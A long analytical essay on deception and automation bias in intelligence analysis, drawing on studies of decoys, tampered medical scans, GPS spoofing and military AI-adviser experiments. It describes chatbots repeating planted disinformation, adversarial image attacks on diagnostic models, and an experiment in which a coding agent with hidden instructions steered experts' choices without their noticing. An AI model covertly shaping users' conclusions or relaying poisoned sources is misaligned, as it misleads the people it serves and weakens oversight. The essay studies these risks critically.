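Barton Whaley, an American scholar, divided deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. A deceiver can hide a launcher by covering it, making it look like a lorry, or confusing observers about which of many objects it is. The deceiver can show something false by imitating a real object, inventing a new one, or drawing attention to the wrong place. Most plans combine hiding and showing, since a dummy launcher in one field makes people less likely to search the next. Hiding is meant to cause omission errors and showing to cause commission errors, so an enemy can try to cause both at once.

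Whaley's scheme describes what deceivers do, and Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) uses experimental psychology to explain why deception works. His main conclusion is that reinforcing what people already believe is far easier than changing their minds. People notice what they expect to see and explain away the rest. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, in order to make its other double agents look more credible. The Germans went on believing the man was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

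Heuer describes several other habits that help a deceiver. People are more confident in a little consistent evidence than in a larger body of evidence that contains some contradictions, so a deceiver gains by controlling as many channels as possible. Once people judge a source reliable, they tend to treat its reports as certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. Impressions also outlast the evidence for them, so an analyst may go on believing a double agent's reports after learning that the enemy controlled the agent.

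These findings came mostly from laboratory experiments, and Heuer acknowledged that they were difficult to apply elsewhere. He repeated several experiments informally with intelligence analysts in training courses and got the same results, but did not publish the details. The historical support comes from Whaley, who examined 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where somebody attempted it, 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed, and the victim had received some warning every time.

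The 91% is probably too high an estimate of how often deception works, because historians write about surprise attacks, while a deception that nobody noticed or believed may leave little trace. Whaley's cases are better evidence that deception can succeed despite leaks than of how often it succeeds.

Experience may protect analysts less against deception than it protected radiologists against wrong advice. Bruce (2020) quotes Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a classic book on warning intelligence, as saying that the most expert analysts may sometimes be as vulnerable as novices. Heuer's theory suggests one reason is that experts have firm expectations, and an enemy who knows those expectations can supply evidence to match.

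A decision aid can add to those expectations. If the software has labelled a site "inactive" for two years, the analyst expects it to be inactive, and an enemy who keeps that label in place has much less persuading to do.

### Deceiving the sensor, the model or the analyst

*Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers*, a paper on computer security, helps sort these possibilities by listing three ways people discover hidden things: observing them directly, collecting evidence and forming hypotheses, and learning from other people or agents. A deceiver has to defeat at least one of these processes. An analyst with a decision aid is partly learning from another agent, which gives the enemy one more thing to attack. How much automation bias matters depends on whether the enemy deceives the sensor, the model or the analyst.

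In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, that looked real through the cameras of Russian drones. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the example does not depend on the exact number. The cameras worked properly, so a Russian officer who rechecked the footage would have seen the same apparent launcher and would have needed another source to detect the decoy. Trusting such footage is not automation bias, because the footage contains no contrary evidence.

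Decoys can also make most of a good detector's alerts wrong, even when it recognises the shape of its target as well as before. Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and 40 copies, and the software flags 90% of each. It flags 45 objects, of which 9 are real, so its positive predictive value is 20% even before counting ordinary false alarms. Without the copies, that value would have been close to 100%.

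An adversary can mislead a model by altering its inputs. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, a 2023 study, tested software that distinguished benign from malignant tumours in images of breast tissue. The software's accuracy fell from 98.90% on ordinary images to 10.99% on images altered to mislead it, much worse than guessing between two answers usually achieves. The alterations steered it towards the wrong answer, whereas random damage to the images would have reduced its accuracy to about chance. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform against someone who can choose its inputs.

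People may do better than the software on such images. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) explain in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an alteration can change the software's answer while leaving the medically important parts of the picture looking the same. A radiologist who looks at the picture can see that the answer is wrong. Automation bias does the most damage here, because the attack succeeds only if the person does not look at the contrary evidence on the screen or does not trust it.

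An adversary can deceive an analyst by planting false text online that a language model then repeats. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites known as Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year tested four chatbots with different questions and found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They thought chatbots mostly drew on the network when better sources were scarce.

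The two results are hard to compare because the questions differed, and neither test involved analysts. Even if the lower figure is more accurate for the public, it may not apply to intelligence work. Analysts often ask about units, companies and officials that few people have written about, so an adversary who publishes a dozen articles about a new air base may supply most of what a chatbot can find. An analyst who opens the cited pages might notice that they all copy one another, but one who reads only the summary may take their agreement for corroboration.

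An enemy can also target the analyst instead of the sensor or the model. Heuer describes how a deceiver might provoke a warning office into issuing several false alerts, so that people take the next alert less seriously. When the analyst then rejects a correct warning from the aid, the enemy has induced algorithm aversion. Encouraging analysts to doubt the machine would help the enemy here, although it would help analysts against altered images.

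### Radiologists and tampered scans

Nearly all the experiments on automation bias in medicine and aviation lack an adversary, but the two fields aren't entirely free of them. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) used AI to add realistic tumours to some CT scans of lungs and to remove real ones from others. Three radiologists, with between two and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that any of them had been altered. Thirty scans had false tumours, 30 had real ones removed, and 20 were untouched. Software that had won a major competition in diagnosing lung cancer also read the scans.

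The radiologists diagnosed the patient correctly in 59 of 60 readings of untouched scans, but in only 10 of 180 readings of altered scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings where the researchers had added false tumours, and missed it in 81 of the 90 where the researchers had removed real ones. The software detected cancer in all 30 scans with false tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with real tumours removed.

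The radiologists mostly read the scans correctly, but the scans no longer showed the patients' lungs accurately, so this is not automation bias either. The experiment is much better evidence of a shared error. The software would have been a useful second reader on ordinary scans, but on altered ones it mostly agreed with the radiologists' mistakes because it relied on the same files they did.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The warning reduced the success rate of false tumours from 99% to 70%, but removals still succeeded 90% of the time. The paper gives 95.8% for removals before the warning, but its detailed results imply that the radiologists missed about 90% of those patients' cancers, so the warning may have made no difference. Suspicious readers can examine a false tumour, but a removed one leaves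 them nothing to examine. Skitka's lesson about errors similarly did not reduce omissions.

The radiologists also called genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their answers. In a further test, one of them identified all ten scans that had a tumour crudely pasted in, but also rejected three of the ten genuine scans. If one scan in 1,000 were fake, a reader with that record would reject about 300 genuine scans for every fake. The 30% false rejection rate comes from one person and ten scans, so the true rate could be far from it.

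Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test with mammograms. Their software could tell cancerous images from healthy ones only moderately well, even when the images were unaltered. The researchers then added or removed signs of cancer in 363 images that it had classified correctly, and it misclassified 251 of them (69.1%). Five breast radiologists, who were asked to tell real images from altered ones but not to make a diagnosis, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

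Zhou and colleagues also trained each of the five radiologists on 100 sets of images, with each set showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. Afterwards, two radiologists were significantly worse at recognising real mammograms, and the other three showed no significant change. The two who got worse had the most experience, 14 and 13 years, but five people are too few to tell whether experience mattered. Image-generating software has improved greatly since 2021, so the detection rates in both studies are probably out of date, and today's fakes may be harder to spot.

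Both studies show that people and software can fail together when someone tampers with the images that both rely on, and that a warning can make people trust genuine images less. The studies are less informative about a contest with an enemy, because in each case the researchers prepared one set of alterations and did not revise it after learning how the radiologists responded. Tampered images were also extremely common in the tests, and no patient depended on the result.

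Mirsky and colleagues recommend that medical scanners attach a digital signature to each image so that a hospital can tell whether anyone has changed the file. An intelligence agency can sign its satellite images in the same way to detect any changes an enemy makes before they reach the analyst. However, signatures don't protect against decoys, because an unaltered photograph of a wooden launcher can still mislead the analyst.

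### False positions in the cockpit

Aviation now has a real-world case of deceived sensors. Aircraft work out their position partly from weak satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that give a false position. IATA (2026), the main association of the world's airlines, says that reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023 and that reports of spoofing nearly tripled (up 193%).

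More reports could partly reflect more willingness to report. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids that problem by using data that aircraft record automatically, though these data show losses of the GPS signal rather than spoofing. Losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The increase slowed in 2025, to a provisional 57.1, although late data may raise that figure.

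Crews notice jamming quickly because the satellite signal disappears, but spoofing can leave a plausible position on the display, sometimes with no warning. An aircraft has other ways to find its position, including inertial sensors, which track its movement from on board, and radio beacons on the ground. However, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA, 2025) warns that some navigation systems may adopt the false satellite position even when the inertial and radio data are correct.

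The same false signal can reach several safety systems. IFALPA lists terrain warnings, runway alerts and warnings of collisions with other aircraft. A pilot who sees the map and the terrain warning agree might reasonably take this as confirmation, even though both used the same counterfeit position. This is a real example of the two-sensor problem, although no one was targeting the pilots.

In March 2024, Captain Dan Carey was flying an American Airlines Boeing 777 over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any mountain, when he got a terrain warning to pull up. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) reports that Carey knew the equipment was wrong. Unlike most of the pilots in the engine-fire experiment, he did not follow the false warning. His altitude was strong evidence against the warning and took no effort to check. A crew descending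 through cloud near high ground would have a much harder decision.

The Aviation Herald's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025) records another false terrain warning, near Tel Aviv on 27 July 2025, after a Boeing 737 lost both GPS receivers. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes false terrain warnings on routes near the Iran war, the Baltic and the Black Sea. IATA adds that the system may also fail to warn when it should. GPS interference can therefore lead a crew into both commission and omission errors, sometimes on the same flight, because the receiver often takes more than 30 minutes to recover.

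A workgroup of aviation specialists considered this the greatest safety concern in its 2024 report on spoofing. A summary published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and describes an "increasing normalization of risk", as one would expect from the hospital studies of overridden alerts. Dismissing the warnings makes sense at 32,000 feet, but the habit is dangerous during a landing, when obeying a false warning usually leads only to a needless climb and ignoring a true one can kill everyone on board.

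In a survey for the workgroup by OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, about 70% of almost 2,000 crew members rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. People who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to answer. The survey also measured only concern, so it doesn't show how many crew members would follow a false position or ignore a real warning.

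An adversary may set out to deceive an analyst, but according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the organisation that represents air traffic control providers, nobody is directly targeting civil aircraft. The aircraft fly through signals that militaries broadcast to mislead drones and missiles. The senders have no reason to study airline crews, learn which instruments they compare and falsify those too. Spoofing can show what happens when a trusted sensor becomes unreliable and how quickly people start to ignore it, but it probably understates what an adversary trying to fool the crew could achieve.

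GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, warns that an attacker could send pilots or controllers fraudulent text messages cancelling a flight's clearance, because the systems that carry those messages have weak protection. GAO presents this as a vulnerability and provides no evidence about how crews would react.

For now, aircrews have an advantage over analysts because they have physical backups. Pilots can look out the window, ask air traffic control for their position or navigate by radio beacons. IATA says these backups support safe operations despite the interference. Analysts who suspect a decoy can sometimes ask for a different sensor, but the enemy may have prepared for that sensor too and will not confirm where the real launcher is.

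### Why deception fails, and what suspicion costs

An enemy cannot always make an aid fail, because deception takes time, people and equipment. A launcher that has to stay in broken snow or under a roof may be in the wrong place to fire, and a convincing radio network for an imaginary brigade needs real operators. Each time the enemy exploits a type of scene that the aid handles badly, it also gives analysts a chance to discover the weakness. Against the aid in the first example, the enemy may decide that keeping 19.4% of its launchers unseen is the best it can manage.

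Deceivers also misjudge their audience. Heuer points out that planners overestimate how clear their message is, because they have discussed it in many meetings and the target has not. The target may miss the planted clues or give weight to something the planners never considered. People tend to keep their existing beliefs, which usually helps a deceiver but is an obstacle when the plan requires changing the target's mind. An analyst who is sure that an attack will come in the north is hard to deceive into expecting one in the south.

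Automation could make it harder for an enemy to deceive analysts. A detector that searches every image for launchers, regardless of where analysts expect an attack, may flag one in a place they would never have looked. An analyst who dismisses the flag because it does not fit those expectations loses the main advantage of the software.

Suspicion also does harm. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans fell into an enemy's hands before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. They were right in one case out of ten, while tossing a coin would have been right in about five. The sample is tiny and probably unrepresentative, because a victim who believed a genuine plan and acted on it might have prevented the surprise that drew historians to the case. Still, it shows that people can be both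 too trusting and too suspicious of the same kind of evidence.

Heuer gives a later example from November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for preparing an attack. Sadat came, and the visit led to a peace treaty. Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly and fits almost any evidence. Analysts who believe in it can assume the enemy planted any report that contradicts it.

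Heuer argues that general alertness to deception does not solve the problem, because an analyst who trusts all the evidence less will rely more on preconceptions. If the adversary has built its plan around those preconceptions, the analyst will reject the true reports and keep the false ones. Collecting more information may not help either. Heuer cites research in which additional information generally made people more confident but not more accurate.

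A better response is to weigh each report with the possibility of deception in mind. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that an enemy will attack in the north and a 30% chance that it will attack in the south. They then intercept an order for a northern attack. Analysts would intercept such an order half the time if the enemy planned to attack in the north, and 5% of the time if it planned to attack in the south and was not trying to deceive anyone. Without deception, then, the order is ten times as likely under a northern plan, and the chance of a northern attack rises from 70% to 96%.

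Now suppose there is a 40% chance that an enemy attacking in the south would plant a false order, which the analysts would intercept half the time. They would then see a northern order in 23% of southern plans:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%.

The chance of a northern attack rises only to 84%. If an enemy attacking in the south would always plant the order, the analysts should stay at 70%. In these examples, suspicion weakens the order as evidence of a northern attack but never makes it evidence of a southern one. The order would be evidence of a southern attack only if analysts were more likely to find it when the enemy planned to attack in the south than when the enemy planned to attack in the north. This can happen, because a deceiver wants people to find the false order while an honest commander tries to hide the real one, but analysts who claim it need an argument based on how they obtained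 the order.

The same calculation applies to a machine's flag. An agency would have to estimate how likely the software is to flag a launcher when one is there, and how likely it is to do so when the enemy wants people to believe one is there. Developers' tests provide only the first estimate. To get the second, an agency could ask some of its own staff to play the enemy and search for scenes, decoys or texts that mislead the software, then report the worst results alongside the average. The value of this exercise would depend on how well the staff imitated a real enemy. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) criticizes laboratory research on lying for a similar reason, which is that inexperienced people lie because an experimenter has asked them to.

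Heuer recommends that analysts write out several explanations of the evidence, including deception, and ask what they would expect to see under each one but have not seen. For questions too large for one person, he suggests a small staff to make the case for deception. Other analysts could then use their sources without suspecting everything, though he warns against letting this staff become an elite or a routine devil's advocate. An agency with decision aids could have the same staff test them, since it would already be studying how the enemy thinks.

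## Experiments with soldiers, intelligence students and professional analysts

Few experiments have tested how soldiers or professional analysts respond to machine advice, and most appeared in 2025 and 2026. The cockpit and clinical findings suggest that they would often follow wrong advice even with contrary evidence in front of them, as Skitka's students did. Soldiers who identified aircraft or approved strikes followed wrong advice much less readily than those findings suggest. Data analysts who worked with a language model did so more often, although their mistakes were more excusable.

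### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 aircraft experiment, the 9,000 participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After most of these answers, an adviser gave its own answer and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

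Participants changed their answer on 23% of the images they got advice on. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

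However, most participants had little reason to defend their first answer. They had got only 53% of the practice images right on average, when guessing would get 50%. Sensibly, people who got every practice image right switched answers less often (about 18% of the time) than people who got none right (more than 25%).

The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the adviser was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Its description didn't indicate this. Given its accuracy, people should have ignored the adviser, but someone who had just read that an AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" had good reason to listen. The experiment shows how readily people changed their minds, but not whether they trusted the adviser more than they should have, given what they knew.

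Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with similar civilians from this survey. They measured automation bias only on trials with an AI adviser and an easier image, where participants could see enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

Those percentages include trials on which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. On trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates still include people who had no right answer to give up because their first answer was wrong. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and civilians about 35%.

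Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures don't support that conclusion because they count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, which must include people who already agreed with it. The AI was right on about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and cadets kept their answer on 229 of them. If 77% of their first answers were right, cadets already agreed with the AI in about 200 of the 229 trials counted as rejections.

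| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, as a share of right answers that the AI disputed (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |
| Kept their answer after right advice, as a share of all easy AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Rejected a correction they needed, as a share of such corrections (rough estimate) | 50% | 80% |

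The rough estimates assume that first answers were as accurate in the real trials as in practice, but they were probably less accurate, because the practice images had no time limit and no hidden features. If cadets were right at first only 60% of the time, they gave up about 14% of their disputed right answers and rejected about 72% of the corrections they needed. On either assumption, they resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, but they may have been only slightly better at accepting right advice.

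Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' results, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The gap in following wrong advice remained after they adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. But five practice images are a crude measure of skill, and West Point selects its students as well as training them. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey.

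The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment. Cadets would be right to respond this way to honest test results, but they would also defer more to a poor system that its developer had oversold.

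The cadets followed far less wrong advice than Skitka's students, but they also had an easier job, since they did one thing at a time and answered before they saw the advice. Answering first seems to have weakened the machine's influence in several medical experiments too. Analysts lose that protection if a detector marks launchers before they have looked at the image. Kahn and colleagues also point out that the aircraft task could not produce omission errors, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without a prompt from an adviser.

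### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, used a closer copy of a real military system. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI system for choosing targets. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians.

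*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI targets, and have done so often enough that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

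This result is strong evidence against assuming that soldiers prefer machines to people, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose personnel approved 60% of strikes based on human information and 50% of strikes based on AI. That would count as aversion to AI, but if a fifth of the AI's targets were civilians, personnel could still have approved most of the strikes on them. Researchers would have to compare approval rates for correct and incorrect recommendations to find out whether personnel catch the mistakes.

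High stakes alone can't explain the gap. A soldier who demands more evidence before risking civilian lives should reject more strikes whether the AI or a human officer recommends them. Rejecting more of the AI's strikes makes sense only if the AI is less reliable or harder to question than the officer. The second reason would fit the finding that extra detail closed the gap. But extra detail improves decisions only if it helps people distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, and it could make decisions worse if it simply leads people to approve more strikes. In the mammography experiments, explanations did little to protect radiologists from wrong suggestions.

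Aversion to automation does not always make military personnel more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

The Israeli experiments seem to conflict with reports that operators in Gaza approved names from Lavender within seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, say those early reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators may have been following a permissive rule, which is a different problem from automation bias. If the early reports were right, the experiments may have missed the pressure that produced the behaviour. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting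 Processes* describes the project as a survey with simulated decisions, and people may think harder about an imaginary strike than about a real one after dozens of others in the same shift. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes research that tried to get closer to real behaviour by putting participants through realistic simulations of moral decisions about lethal force and recording what they did. The findings suggest that people may sometimes ignore an AI system's data entirely, although most researchers assume that they always give it some consideration. This could be mistaken for algorithm aversion when a soldier was too busy to look at the screen and had not decided to distrust the system.

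### German soldiers and a chemical attack

Approving a strike is a yes-or-no decision, whereas most analysts have to find information and write an answer. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, studied this second kind of work with 29 German soldiers on a master's programme in intelligence and security studies. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the poison gas attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, while Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit a store of gas belonging to insurgents.

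All the soldiers had the same 50 news articles. About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the same keywords. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles, and tagged people, places, organisations and dates. The other 15 had a keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, and another five minutes to judge how likely various statements were.

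The soldiers with AI scored an average of 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers. On questions that required an argument, which had less clear-cut answers, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference, but the tool may still have helped. The AI group earned 5.7 points in total on these questions and the other group 4.1, and an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a real gain of that size. Most of these questions also came late in the task, when both groups were running out of time.

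The soldiers with AI also made probability judgments somewhat closer to those of experts, although they were no more confident in them. The experts were seven experienced military analysts, whose judgments served as the ground truth for the whole experiment. They worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average. Agreement with them is a reasonable measure of quality, but they could share a mistake because they read the same 50 articles, particularly about a disputed attack.

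The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's output, so the experiment can't measure automation bias. The gain of 6.7 points combines the help from correct output with any harm from incorrect output. Requiring soldiers to cite a source doesn't rule out such harm, because they could copy the AI's reference without reading the article. In a follow-up, researchers could plant a summary that attributes Russia's explanation to France and count how many soldiers repeat the mistake.

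### Data analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Many intelligence questions have no agreed right answer, so researchers could not plant an error in them. An analyst estimating whether a government will survive the year has to decide which past crises are comparable and how much weight to give a general's silence. Two careful analysts could make different choices and reach different conclusions. The CIA and other agencies call this work estimative.

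*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on choices of this kind. Fifty professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the experiment and summarises it for a wider audience in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

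The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure a farm's success by its crop per hectare or by its crop per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

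Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the difference implies that about 72% of choices depended on which option the agent favoured. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent had favoured.

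The choices of method also affected the conclusion. The agent's preferences alone could predict 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% figure came from an exploratory analysis, so it is less reliable than the 86%. In a test the researchers had planned, the agent's preference about the recommendation itself shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through a series of technical choices than by arguing for it directly.

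Most participants did not seem to recognise this influence. More than half said that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Like the pilots who remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, they would have given unreliable accounts of how they reached their decisions. A reviewer who asked for their reasons would have heard sensible ones, usually without any mention of the agent.

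It is hard to call any single one of these choices an error, since both options were defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues also can't tell whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. The danger for intelligence work is that many analysts might go along with the same agent. Suppose three analysts at different agencies each face a choice between two equally reasonable assumptions, and that left alone each would be equally likely to pick either. All three would agree 25% of the time. If they use agents with the same preference and follow it as often as these participants did, all three agree

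0.86³ + 0.14³ = 64%

of the time. A minister who knew nothing about the agents might take that agreement as corroboration.

These participants were not intelligence analysts, and the differences could matter. They were data specialists who had just heard of a fictional cooperative, so they had no existing opinions about it, unlike an analyst who has followed one country for ten years. They also had no sceptical colleagues to satisfy and no enemy planting data, and nobody would suffer if they chose badly. They were more like an analyst who has just taken over an unfamiliar account.

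The size of the effect may also be unusual. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a paper about programming with AI, notes that the experiment used one task and one model, and that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. Of the 61 people they recruited, 50 used the agent. Cornelißen adds that they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This flaw is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 86% against 50%.

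Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest asking experts for their own view first, or having the agent make the best case for each option. Their results give some reason to doubt that asking first would be enough, because among people who had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. A written judgment with reasons might hold up better than a passing remark to an agent, but the experiment did not test this.

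### Visible evidence and open-ended work

The cadets' 8% and the data analysts' 86% measure different things. A cadet who followed wrong advice had to disregard a wing or tail visible on the screen, whereas a data analyst who followed the agent gave up nothing obvious, because the other method was no better. When two options are equally good, people have little reason to spend time resisting the one suggested to them.

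The form of the help also differed. The aircraft adviser gave a one-line verdict on a question the cadet had already answered. Claude Code did much of the work itself and supplied arguments, often before the analyst had a firm view. This difference probably matters, since Jones and colleagues found conversation more persuasive than a one-line hint.

People may also fail to notice that an agent has made a choice. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of a tool that shows the routes an agent could have taken through a data analysis, found that participants rarely considered alternatives on their own. When a machine classifies an aircraft as friendly or hostile, the alternative to its answer is obvious, but a person reading an agent's results may never think of other methods it could have used.

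Language models can also make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only partly. The participants were not analysts, and an AI that is always wrong is an extreme case. The German soldiers, whose AI was mostly helpful, became no more confident. Still, intelligence analysts often ought to say that they don't know, and an experiment with two possible answers and no option to abstain would miss any effect of AI on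 their willingness to do so.

On this account, analysts would resist a machine more when they can see the evidence and have formed their own view, and less when the machine helps decide what the question is and which evidence counts. This fits the finding that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight when they had the X-ray in front of them. It fits less well with the finding that radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, because they could see those images too. The mammograms were often ambiguous, however, so seeing the evidence may help only when people can interpret it with confidence.

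Other explanations are possible. The soldiers may have been more sceptical because of their training, or because they were making decisions about weapons instead of farms. The 2026 experiment also used a capable agent whose advice participants could see was useful, while the aircraft adviser was a line of text. No experiment has given the same people both kinds of task with the same quality of advice, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

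The German experiment allows a small comparison between automatic tags and summaries within one group. Three soldiers had planned to use the tags to find relevant articles, but gave up after noticing that the software had labelled people as places. Users remained confident in the summaries, rating them 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for the tags. This may be because the tagging errors were obvious, whereas a reader would have to read the whole article to notice that a summary had left out a caveat. Three people are too few to prove this, and some soldiers disliked the tags mainly because the summaries already did the same job.
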